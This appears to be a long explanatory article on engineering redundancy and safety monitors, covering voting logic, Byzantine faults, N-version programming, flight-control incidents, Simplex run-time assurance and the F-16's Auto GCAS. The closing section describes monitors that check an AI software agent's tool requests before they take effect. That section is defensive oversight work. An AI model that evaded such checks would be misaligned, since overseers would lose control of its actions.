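| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two out of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Two-out-of-four voting misses a hazard only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel fails independently with a probability of 0.01, the probability of this is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. Two-out-of-four voting causes about twice as many false trips as two-out-of-three, because six pairs of channels could signal falsely at once instead of three. Many nuclear plants accept the extra false trips because technicians can take one channel out for testing and still have two-out-of-three protection.

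### When units receive different values

A vote can fail if the computers start from different data. Digital circuits read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. A failing transmitter may produce a voltage in between, which one receiver reads as 1 and another as 0. Computers that are working correctly can then reach different results. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). The paper, by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, compares the computers to generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

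Three units cannot reliably handle even one such fault. Suppose unit A sends a reading to B and C, which then tell each other what they received. C received 10 from A, but B reports that A sent 20. Either A is faulty and sent two different numbers, or B is faulty and is misreporting. C has the same messages in either case, so it must respond in the same way. It has to use 10, because that is the correct response if B is faulty. By the same reasoning, B has to use 20 if that is what it received from A. If A is the faulty unit, the two healthy units therefore act on different numbers.

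A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. A sends its reading to B, C and D, and each of them passes it on to the other two. B, C and D then each take the majority of their three values, or a fixed default if all three differ. If A is faulty, B, C and D hold the same three values and make the same choice. If D is faulty, B and C each hold A's true reading at least twice, so they choose it regardless of what D sent them.

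A system needs 3*f* + 1 units to tolerate *f* faults of this kind, as Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980. 3*f* units are not enough. If they were, engineers could divide them into three groups of *f*, treat each group as a single unit, and have three units that tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Two faults therefore require seven units and three require ten. Ordinary majority voting needs only 2*f* + 1, but it relies on every receiver getting the same value from a faulty unit. The extra exchanges also take up part of the time available. Digital signatures that a faulty unit cannot forge reduce the number of units required, because B can then prove what A sent.

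### Failures that the channels share

The voting formula holds only if the channels fail independently. A fire, a flood or a loss of cooling can disable all of them at once, and so can a technician who makes the same calibration mistake on each. In 1989, debris from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, and the aircraft crashed while trying to land at Sioux City, Iowa.

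Engineers often represent such common-cause failures with beta, the share of a channel's failures that affect every channel at once. If a channel fails 1 per cent of the time and beta is 5 per cent, shared failures disable the system 0.05 per cent of the time. With voting, independent failures disable it about 0.03 per cent of the time, so shared failures account for almost two-thirds of the total of nearly 0.08 per cent.

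Adding a fourth channel and switching to two-out-of-four voting would almost eliminate the contribution from independent failures, but the total failure probability would still be 0.05 per cent. With better components, shared failures account for even more of the total. If each channel fails 0.1 per cent of the time, shared failures contribute 0.005 per cent and independent ones only about 0.0003 per cent. Engineers then gain more by separating power supplies, cable routes and equipment rooms than by adding channels. Beta is hard to measure because shared failures are rare in well-designed equipment, so a very low failure probability calculated for a redundant system may rest largely on judgement.

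Shared failure is most extreme in software, because identical copies of a program contain identical errors. When the copies all receive an input that triggers one of these errors, they produce the same wrong answer, and that answer wins the vote.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all of them and votes on the results. If the teams' errors are independent, engineers can apply the voting formula to software.

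In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence task. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared the results with a reference program's.

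Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of the tests, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in roughly 130 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

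Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, several compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is valid in mathematics but can give the wrong answer with a computer's limited precision. Other programs failed on the same unusual inputs because of unrelated errors.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why separate teams might fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, and people tend to go wrong on the hard ones. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. The probability that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is then

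*P*(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose several programs all handle the same 99 per cent of inputs correctly, but each has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any of the remaining 1 per cent. Each program fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs overall. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs. They actually fail together on 1 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent of inputs, or once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. This can happen even if the teams that wrote the programs never communicate or copy from each other.

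### The case for diverse design

Avižienis and his colleagues objected that the experiment did not test N-version programming as they recommended it. They wanted stricter rules for separating teams and clarifying the specification, and more thorough testing of each program. In their own study, published in 1988, teams wrote automatic landing software in six programming languages, and the researchers found few errors that appeared in more than one version.

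Knight and Leveson replied to their critics in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had not claimed that diverse programs were useless. This defence is sound, and it matters because the independence assumption allowed engineers to calculate extremely low failure rates by multiplying modest ones.

The 1986 data even support diversity. If three of the 27 programs vote, and the vote fails whenever at least two of them fail, the voted system fails in about 37 of the million tests, averaged over every possible trio. The average single program fails in about 700, or about 19 times as many. If the programs failed independently, the voted system would fail in only about one test in a million.

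Separate teams cost money, which a developer could instead spend on writing and testing one program more carefully. Six of the 27 programs never failed in the experiment, so each did better than the average trio. But nobody could have identified those six from the 200 acceptance tests, which all 27 had passed. Les Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that several versions were still the better investment, because developers did not know how to make a single version good enough.

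In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller strengthened the theoretical case for having two teams use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. The probability that both programs fail on a random input is the product of their average failure probabilities plus the covariance, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be difficult for both. If the methods are different enough, the covariance can be negative, and the pair is then more reliable than it would be if the failures were independent. Engineers still have to find out whether their two methods have this property, because using separate teams doesn't guarantee it.

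Aircraft makers guard against shared failures in different ways. Airbus uses different hardware and software in its main and secondary flight control computers. For the 777, Boeing used three types of processor in each flight control computer but compiled the same source code for all three. Boeing's approach protects against a flaw in a processor or compiler, but not against an error in the source code. Neither approach protects against a mistake in the shared requirements.

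### Ariane 501: a spare with the same error

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and motion. The units had the same hardware and software, and one ran as a backup to the other.

The software came from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had been useful on earlier rockets. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

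About 37 seconds into the flight, the spare unit failed to convert the number and shut down. The active unit failed for the same reason 72 milliseconds later, leaving no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces tore it apart, and its self-destruct system fired.

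The developers had deliberately left the conversion unprotected. They had identified seven numbers that might overflow when converted, but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below its limit. The other three were safe on Ariane 4. The developers and their customers had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the requirements for the unit, so no one tested it against the conditions it would meet. The board criticised a design approach that dealt only with random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to the spare helps when a component breaks, but not when both units run the same program on the same data.

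British air traffic control suffered a similar failure in August 2023. A flight plan contained two different waypoints with the same name, and both the main system and its backup went into a fail-safe mode when they tried to process it. The disruption cost airlines about £100 million. The air traffic company NATS called this a "one in 15 million" event, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026). But however rare such an input is, the backup offers little protection against it, because it will process the same input moments later.

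### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when its nose pitched down twice without any command from the pilots. More than 100 people were injured, some after hitting the ceiling. The crew landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

One of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending occasional false values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight control computers therefore push the nose down when they calculate that a stall is near. Some of the false values were above 50 degrees, when the true angle was about 2.

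The median of 2, 2 and 50 is 2, so an ordinary three-way vote would have ignored the false value. For the angle of attack, however, the computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2, whose sensors were on opposite sides of the aircraft. Unit 1 was the faulty one. To prevent a bad value from entering the average, Airbus had added a filter, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described in its final report of 2011:

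1. The computer compared each unit's value with the median of all three.
2. If the value from unit 1 or 2 was too far from the median, the computer stopped using the live average and kept the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the value stayed wrong for more than one second, the computer ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. If the value had returned to normal, the computer went back to the live average when the 1.2 seconds were over.

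The filter could handle a brief spike or a lasting error. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the false value entered the average. This happened on Flight 72, according to *Single Event Upset* by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart made the computers react as if the aircraft was stalling.

The aircraft had three of these flight control computers, each with its own monitoring, but they all processed the angle of attack in the same way, so comparing them could not expose an error they shared. The ATSB found that this was the only known case in 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the similar A340. It never established what caused the air data unit to malfunction. Airbus redesigned the filter, which was the right priority because a sound filter would have protected the aircraft whatever had gone wrong inside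 the unit.

### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The NTSB's preliminary report, available on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025), gives these details.

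The pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. JetBlue told the US aviation regulator that flight recorder data pointed to ELAC 2, which the airline's mechanics replaced. The autopilot stayed on throughout, according to the airline's report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025).

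Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls." Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), said investigators had found that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions were not affected. The alert warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

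*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that the recall involved about 6,000 jets. From 29 November, European regulators barred affected aircraft from carrying passengers until airlines had replaced L104 with the previous version, L103+. The change took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, but some older ones needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. By 1 December, fewer than 100 jets still needed the fix. Mechanics had to change both ELACs on each aircraft, because the reserve computer ran the same vulnerable software as the main one.

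SIDC disputes Airbus's explanation. No burst of high-energy protons from the Sun was in progress in late October, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from elsewhere more likely. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the International Civil Aviation Organization's Asia and Pacific office, states that solar radiation was elevated at the time but gives no measurements. SIDC's account is more convincing because it refers to the specific kind of solar event that would matter. The dispute is about the particle's origin, though, and a cosmic ray could corrupt the same data.

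A solar storm arrived on 11 and 12 November, before the recall. Balloon instruments measured radiation at about 40,000 feet at nearly ten times its normal level. Aircraft with L104 were still in service, yet SIDC mentions no further upset. This is weak evidence that the fault needed an unusual combination of circumstances as well as radiation.

A particle strike would also not explain why redundancy failed to stop one corrupted computer from moving the elevator, which is the more important question. Daniels suspects, though he says this is a guess, that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked safeguards such as triple copies of critical data. This would explain why only L104 was vulnerable when the earlier software ran on the same hardware. Airbus's alert links L104 to a package of changes called "Safety Beyond Standard", so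 the company may have introduced the weakness while trying to make the aircraft safer.

The official findings are more cautious than Airbus's announcement. The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside dates to 29 January 2026, appears to be its latest on the case. According to the report, Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". In July 2026, the European regulator EASA replaced the emergency order of November 2025 with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which again describes an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor. Neither document mentions radiation, and the NTSB has not announced a probable cause.

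Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's manufacturer, Thales. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point out that the French investigators referred to a switch between ELACs, not to solar radiation. But data corrupted by radiation could have caused the switch, so the two explanations are compatible. The lawsuit also alleges that JetBlue already knew of problems with the computers, which no court has yet tested.

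### Three hydraulic systems in four seconds

An A320 uses three hydraulic systems, called green, blue and yellow, to move its control surfaces. On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320neo flying from Phuket to Delhi lost pressure in the green system at 36,000 feet. Four seconds later, its flight control system detected the loss of the other two. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rose 372 feet above its assigned height and then dropped 292 feet below it. All three systems recovered within seconds. Medical teams treated 24 people, four of them for serious injuries, according to Business Standard's *A-I Phuket flight incident*, which summarises the Indian investigators' preliminary report.

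When an Air India flight from Phuket to Delhi lost all three hydraulic systems, its elevators and ailerons drifted without control for about four seconds, and the co-pilot's attempt to push the nose down had no effect, according to Airbus's initial reading of the flight data, reported in NDTV's *For 4 Seconds, Air India Phuket-Delhi Plane Had No Flight Controls*. Airbus suggested a faulty pressure switch as a possible cause but reached no definite conclusion. Business Today's *Air India Phuket-Delhi flight lost all three hydraulic systems* reports that the aircraft had also been flying for a week with a permitted defect involving its power transfer unit, which lets one hydraulic system pressurise another. Three unrelated failures within four seconds would be very unlikely, so the systems probably failed from a shared cause, but investigators have not yet identified one.

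## Independent monitors that can overrule the main controller

Voting cannot correct an error that most of the channels share. In another approach, a complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, while a simple monitor checks its commands and hands control to a simple backup before an accident becomes unavoidable. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work.

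### A complex controller with a simple backup

Lui Sha explained the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Computer scientists call the design Simplex, and aviation engineers usually call it run-time assurance. According to Crenshaw (2008), the design combines two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha used sorting as an illustration. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to prove correct, while a slow one is easy to prove. A computer can run the fast program, check that the list is in order, and run the slow one if it isn't. The check can wait until the fast program has finished because a badly sorted list does no harm until someone uses it. But a car starts to respond to a steering or braking command at once, so a monitor has to predict the command's consequences before letting it through.

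In a Simplex system, the *advanced controller* proposes each command. The monitor, or *decision module*, predicts whether the backup, or *baseline controller*, could still keep the system safe after that command. If so, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise the backup takes over. The backup in a car might do nothing except brake in its lane. It couldn't drive the car to a destination, but it only has to work for the few seconds when the advanced controller has gone wrong.

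### What engineers have to prove

A car 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. A monitor that looked only for collisions would accept this state. Simplex therefore relies on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. Engineers have to prove three things:

1. From every state in the recoverable region, the backup prevents harm, even under the worst disturbances the designers assumed.
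2. The monitor lets a command through only if the system will still be in the recoverable region at the next check.
3. The switch gives the backup control within the assumed time, even if the advanced controller has crashed or is using all the computer's processing power.

If the system starts in the recoverable region, it will still be there at the next check and, by the same reasoning, at every later check. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so a company can rewrite or retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

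The recoverable region is easy to calculate for a car on a straight road and hard for most other machines. Yang, Islam and colleagues describe one method in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. Engineers look for a mathematical function, called a barrier certificate, that is positive in every unsafe state and can never rise from zero or below to a positive value while the backup is in control. Any state where the function is zero or negative is then recoverable.

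A backup that does something more complicated than braking may be hard to verify in advance. Mehmood and colleagues (2021) propose Black-Box Simplex, which checks the backup at run time instead. At each step, the backup supplies a complete sequence of future commands, such as full braking for the next four seconds. The monitor simulates the advanced controller's next command followed by that sequence. If the whole path is safe and ends in a safe state, the monitor allows the command and stores the sequence. If not, it runs the sequence it stored at the previous step, which it has already checked. A poor backup makes the system stop more often but does not make it dangerous. Engineers still have to trust the monitor and its model of how the machine moves.

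### The last safe moment to brake

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. The backup needs a time *τ* to start braking, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate *a*. The car covers *vτ* before it starts to slow down and *v*²/(2*a*) while it brakes, so the monitor must act when the distance to the obstacle falls to

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a 0.2-second delay needs 44 metres to stop, 4 during the delay and 40 while braking. If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 40 metres away before intervening, the car would hit it at about 6 metres per second.

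The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, and a faulty controller could accelerate the car during that time. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the monitor has to act at about 47 metres.

If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared, the formula requires braking to start about 71 metres from the obstacle. A monitor that still assumes 5 metres per second squared waits until the car is 44 metres away, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 13 metres per second. This happens even though the software and the mathematics are correct, because the proof holds only when its assumed values are accurate.

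Designers could assume that every road is slippery. On a dry road, the monitor would then brake 27 metres, or 1.3 seconds, too early, and would often interrupt a controller that was about to brake anyway. They could instead have the car estimate the road's grip, but that adds another measurement that can be wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, address the related problem of physical failures. They add an uncertainty monitor that can trigger the switch to the backup independently of the usual rule, which is based on a fixed set of states. They also design the backup to tolerate certain faults, because a backup that works only on an undamaged machine may fail when the system needs it.

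### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor either accepts a command or replaces it with the backup's. With a *control barrier function*, the monitor can instead adjust the command by as little as necessary. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x* that is zero or positive in the states they want to allow and negative in all others. The monitor then permits only commands that satisfy

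d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

where *α* is a positive number. (More general versions replace *αh* with another increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero.) When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks too, and at zero *h* may not fall at all. If *h* starts at *h*₀, it is still at least *h*₀e^(−*αt*) after a time *t*, which is always above zero. The guarantee requires that at least one command the machine can carry out satisfies the inequality in every allowed state.

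For the car, let *h* be the distance that would remain after full braking, *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), and ignore the delay. If the controller requests an acceleration *u*, then *h* changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*a*. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

With *v* = 20, *a* = 5 and *α* = 0.5, the monitor allows the following:

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | What the car may do |
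|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | Accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The monitor usually chooses the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested, so a controller that is already braking hard enough keeps full control. A larger *α* delays the intervention. If *α* were 2, the car could hold its speed until 50 metres from the obstacle but would then have to brake more sharply. The inequality depends on the same assumption about the brakes as the simpler formula. On the wet road, it soon requires more braking than the tyres can provide, and the guarantee no longer applies.

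Aircraft are harder to control in this way because moving the stick changes the aircraft's pitch first, then its vertical speed, and only then its height. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a form of barrier function suited to such indirect effects to keep a fighter from hitting the ground. The US Air Force already has a system for this purpose, which works more like Simplex.

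### Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may be concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out in a tight turn that drained the blood from their brain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force lost over forty years to these accidents. Extra training did not prevent them, and neither did audible and visual warnings. An unconscious or overloaded pilot could miss the warnings, and they came so often that other pilots learned to ignore them.

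The warnings had to leave pilots time to react. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 290 metres before it levels off if it immediately pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). A pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning loses another 280 metres first. The warning must therefore sound at nearly twice the height at which an automatic system would have to act, and a pilot on a low-level attack may often fly between those two heights deliberately.

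The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can wait until the pilot would be too late. Griffin and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, by rolling until its wings were level and then pulling up at 5 g.
2. It searches a digital terrain map in a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft, which bends into a turn. In a steep dive, it searches an octagon instead, because the aircraft could come out of the dive in any direction.
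3. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and takes the highest point in each, which produces a side view of the ground ahead.
4. If the predicted recovery path touches the ground anywhere in that view, the flight control computer carries out the recovery, called a *fly-up*, and then returns control to the pilot.

The monitor predicts the aircraft's recovery path rather than its current course, so it tests whether the backup would still work. A model that underestimates the aircraft's agility causes needless fly-ups, and one that overestimates it causes crashes. According to the FAA VAIL Project, engineers build the model from simulated or real recovery manoeuvres, and checking it is critical to verifying the whole system.

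### Why the designers put false trips first

Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If a fly-up might endanger the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system must stay inactive, even if the aircraft may then hit the ground. Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and they probably would if it kept interrupting low-level flights. It therefore makes sense to penalize false trips heavily, even though a missed collision can be fatal.

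*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers measured what pilots would tolerate. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. These flights established the latest moment when a pilot would still consider an automatic recovery premature. The *nuisance budget* is the time between that moment and the last moment when the best possible recovery would just clear the ground. Earlier designs used height above the ground instead of time, which is a poor measure because a fast dive uses up the same height much sooner than a shallow one.

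Auto GCAS has to act within the nuisance budget. If the combined errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path exceed that budget, the designers must accept either some needless fly-ups or some crashes.

Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that the absence of false alarms increased their trust the most. The pilots also liked the familiar recovery manoeuvre and the two arrowheads on the cockpit display that move towards each other as a fly-up approaches. The interviews convincingly explain why pilots accepted the system, but these were experienced test pilots, and some of the researchers came from organisations that had developed it. The arrowheads could also tempt pilots to fly closer to the ground than before. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect Auto GCAS to help every time may use it as a combat tool,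 although it is designed for pilots who fly as if it were not there.

### How much the pilot can override

The test team at first let pilots override every part of an automatic recovery, because pilots insisted on having the final say. But in some hard pull-ups, an override of only 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, according to the test engineer Mark Skoog, quoted in a document from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The designers therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. Pilots could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, or press a paddle switch on the stick to turn the system off.

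This resembles the rule that reactor operators may add protection but not remove it while it is needed, except that a pilot may also cancel the protection entirely. Pressing the switch takes a deliberate decision, so a dazed or startled pilot is unlikely to do it by accident. Blocking a pilot's steering seems reasonable when the system acts this late, because even a small movement in the wrong direction can use up the remaining height.

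### Lives saved

Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, that the development programme ended in 2010 after 103 test flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. These results could not rule out a failure rate of one in 600, and test pilots had planned the dives, so evidence from real emergencies is more useful.

The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in its F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reported that the system saved two pilots within four months, one of them during a steep attack on a ground target. Shapiro describes another case, in which a student passed out in a turn at more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the system rolled the aircraft upright and put it into a climb.

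In 2020, two more pilots passed out over Nevada, at 15,800 and 17,000 feet. Auto GCAS began to pull up at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other. Both pilots woke during the recovery and helped to complete it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that they would have acted too late on their own (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*). Any count of lives saved depends on this kind of judgement about what would have happened without the system.

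The Air Force Research Laboratory's official account, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because it includes a later save. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the company's count as a minimum. When the count was only four, the Air Force predicted that Auto GCAS would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, a forecast the system has already exceeded.

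These totals are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they do not show how often it misses one or triggers a needless fly-up. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions, which matches the design goal that Lyons and colleagues describe. The engineers set that goal by studying past accidents. To measure how much Auto GCAS reduces collisions in service, analysts would need to compare accident rates per flight hour with and without it, allowing for changes in how pilots fly. The system is spreading to more aircraft. Lockheed Martin planned to put it in F-35s from 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic warfare aircraft.

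### Monitors around learned controllers

Simplex is particularly attractive for a car or robot controlled by a neural network, because nobody can prove how a large network will respond to every possible input. The monitor can still be an ordinary program with written rules.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The car starts 95 metres behind another travelling at a steady 50 km/h and must stay more than 10 metres away. Its faulty controller commands acceleration too often, and without a monitor the gap would eventually fall below 10 metres. The monitor delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the gap reaches 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds it sends a command to hold speed, at 9 seconds it blocks another acceleration, and at 10.67 seconds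 it sends a command to slow down.

The controller issued commands once a second, and the monitor issued two of its own in between. A monitor that could only accept or reject the controller's commands would have had to wait for the next one. The example assumes that the car in front never brakes, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how safe it would be on a road.

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested several monitors on 108 simulated drives each. They introduced faults that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste too much fuel to finish its route. None of these faults necessarily causes a collision.

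| What the monitor checked | Successful drives | Faults detected | Fallback actions per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Collision risk (a Simplex monitor) | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Whether the car was breaking a mission rule now | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicted collisions and mission failures | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor worked as designed, but its designers had defined safety as avoiding collisions, so it did not react when a car drove smoothly into a restricted area. The monitor that checked only the current situation detected 41 per cent of the faults and intervened about 30 times per drive, but drives succeeded no more often than without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened after the mission had become much harder to complete. The predictive monitor did better because it simulated the next few steps before the car carried out a command.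 The simulation took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

This is solid evidence that a monitor should look ahead, since the difference between 44 and 73 per cent is much larger than the margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The evidence about learned controllers is weaker, because the main tests used a planner with written rules, and a neural network supplied the commands only in a small trial with 36 drives per method. The researchers also chose faults of the kinds their own monitor could recognise, and it still missed about four in ten of them.

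### Monitors that share the controller's data

A monitor can also fail because it receives the same wrong information as the controller. Suppose a car's camera shows an obstacle at 80 metres when it is at 40. The controller does not brake, and a monitor that relies on the same camera calculates that it can wait for another 36 metres. A separate radar could reveal the error, as long as the two sensors do not share a power supply or some other weakness.

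Learned controllers for robots make this harder because a camera image leaves out much of what a monitor would need to check. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of such robots, points out that an image can show an object's shape without revealing its weight or how slippery it is. A closed gripper does not prove that the robot is holding an object. Objects may also move while the computer is choosing an action, so a movement that was correct for the last image can be wrong by the time the arm starts. A monitor that checks the movement against that same image will approve it.

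Auto GCAS has a similar problem. Its first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured the distance to the ground directly below but could not detect a mountain ahead. The map introduced in 1992 covers the terrain for miles around, but the system can now misjudge the ground if its position or map is wrong. Some of the equipment that supplies this information has no backup. The designers therefore put the fly-up function in the redundant flight control computer and added integrity monitors, which check that the other equipment is working before they allow a fly-up. If it is not working, the monitors block the fly-up and leave the aircraft unprotected.

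After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in early 2026, many people asked whether Auto GCAS, which Taiwan had ordered but not yet installed, would have saved the pilot. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), former F-16 instructor Huang Yang-te warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

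Taiwan was still waiting partly because its F-16s have analogue flight control computers, which cannot run the Auto GCAS software. For aircraft of this type, Griffin and colleagues added a digital processor to each of the computer's four redundant branches. The processors add their commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these reach the old circuits, which are unchanged. Only the added parts need new safety testing, and the protection is less likely to damage a control system that already works.

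### Checking what AI software agents do

An AI software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems. It can take many actions in the time a person needs to read about one. A monitor can stop an action when the agent sends a request to a tool, before anything outside the agent has changed.

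Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, recommends such a check for a rule only if software can observe the action and the relevant facts in advance, the rule gives a definite answer, the organisation can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. Koch's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. Software can check whether a supplier is on the approved list, or whether an order exceeds €5,000 and needs a manager's approval. Deciding whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly takes judgement about the context, so Koch leaves fairness to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

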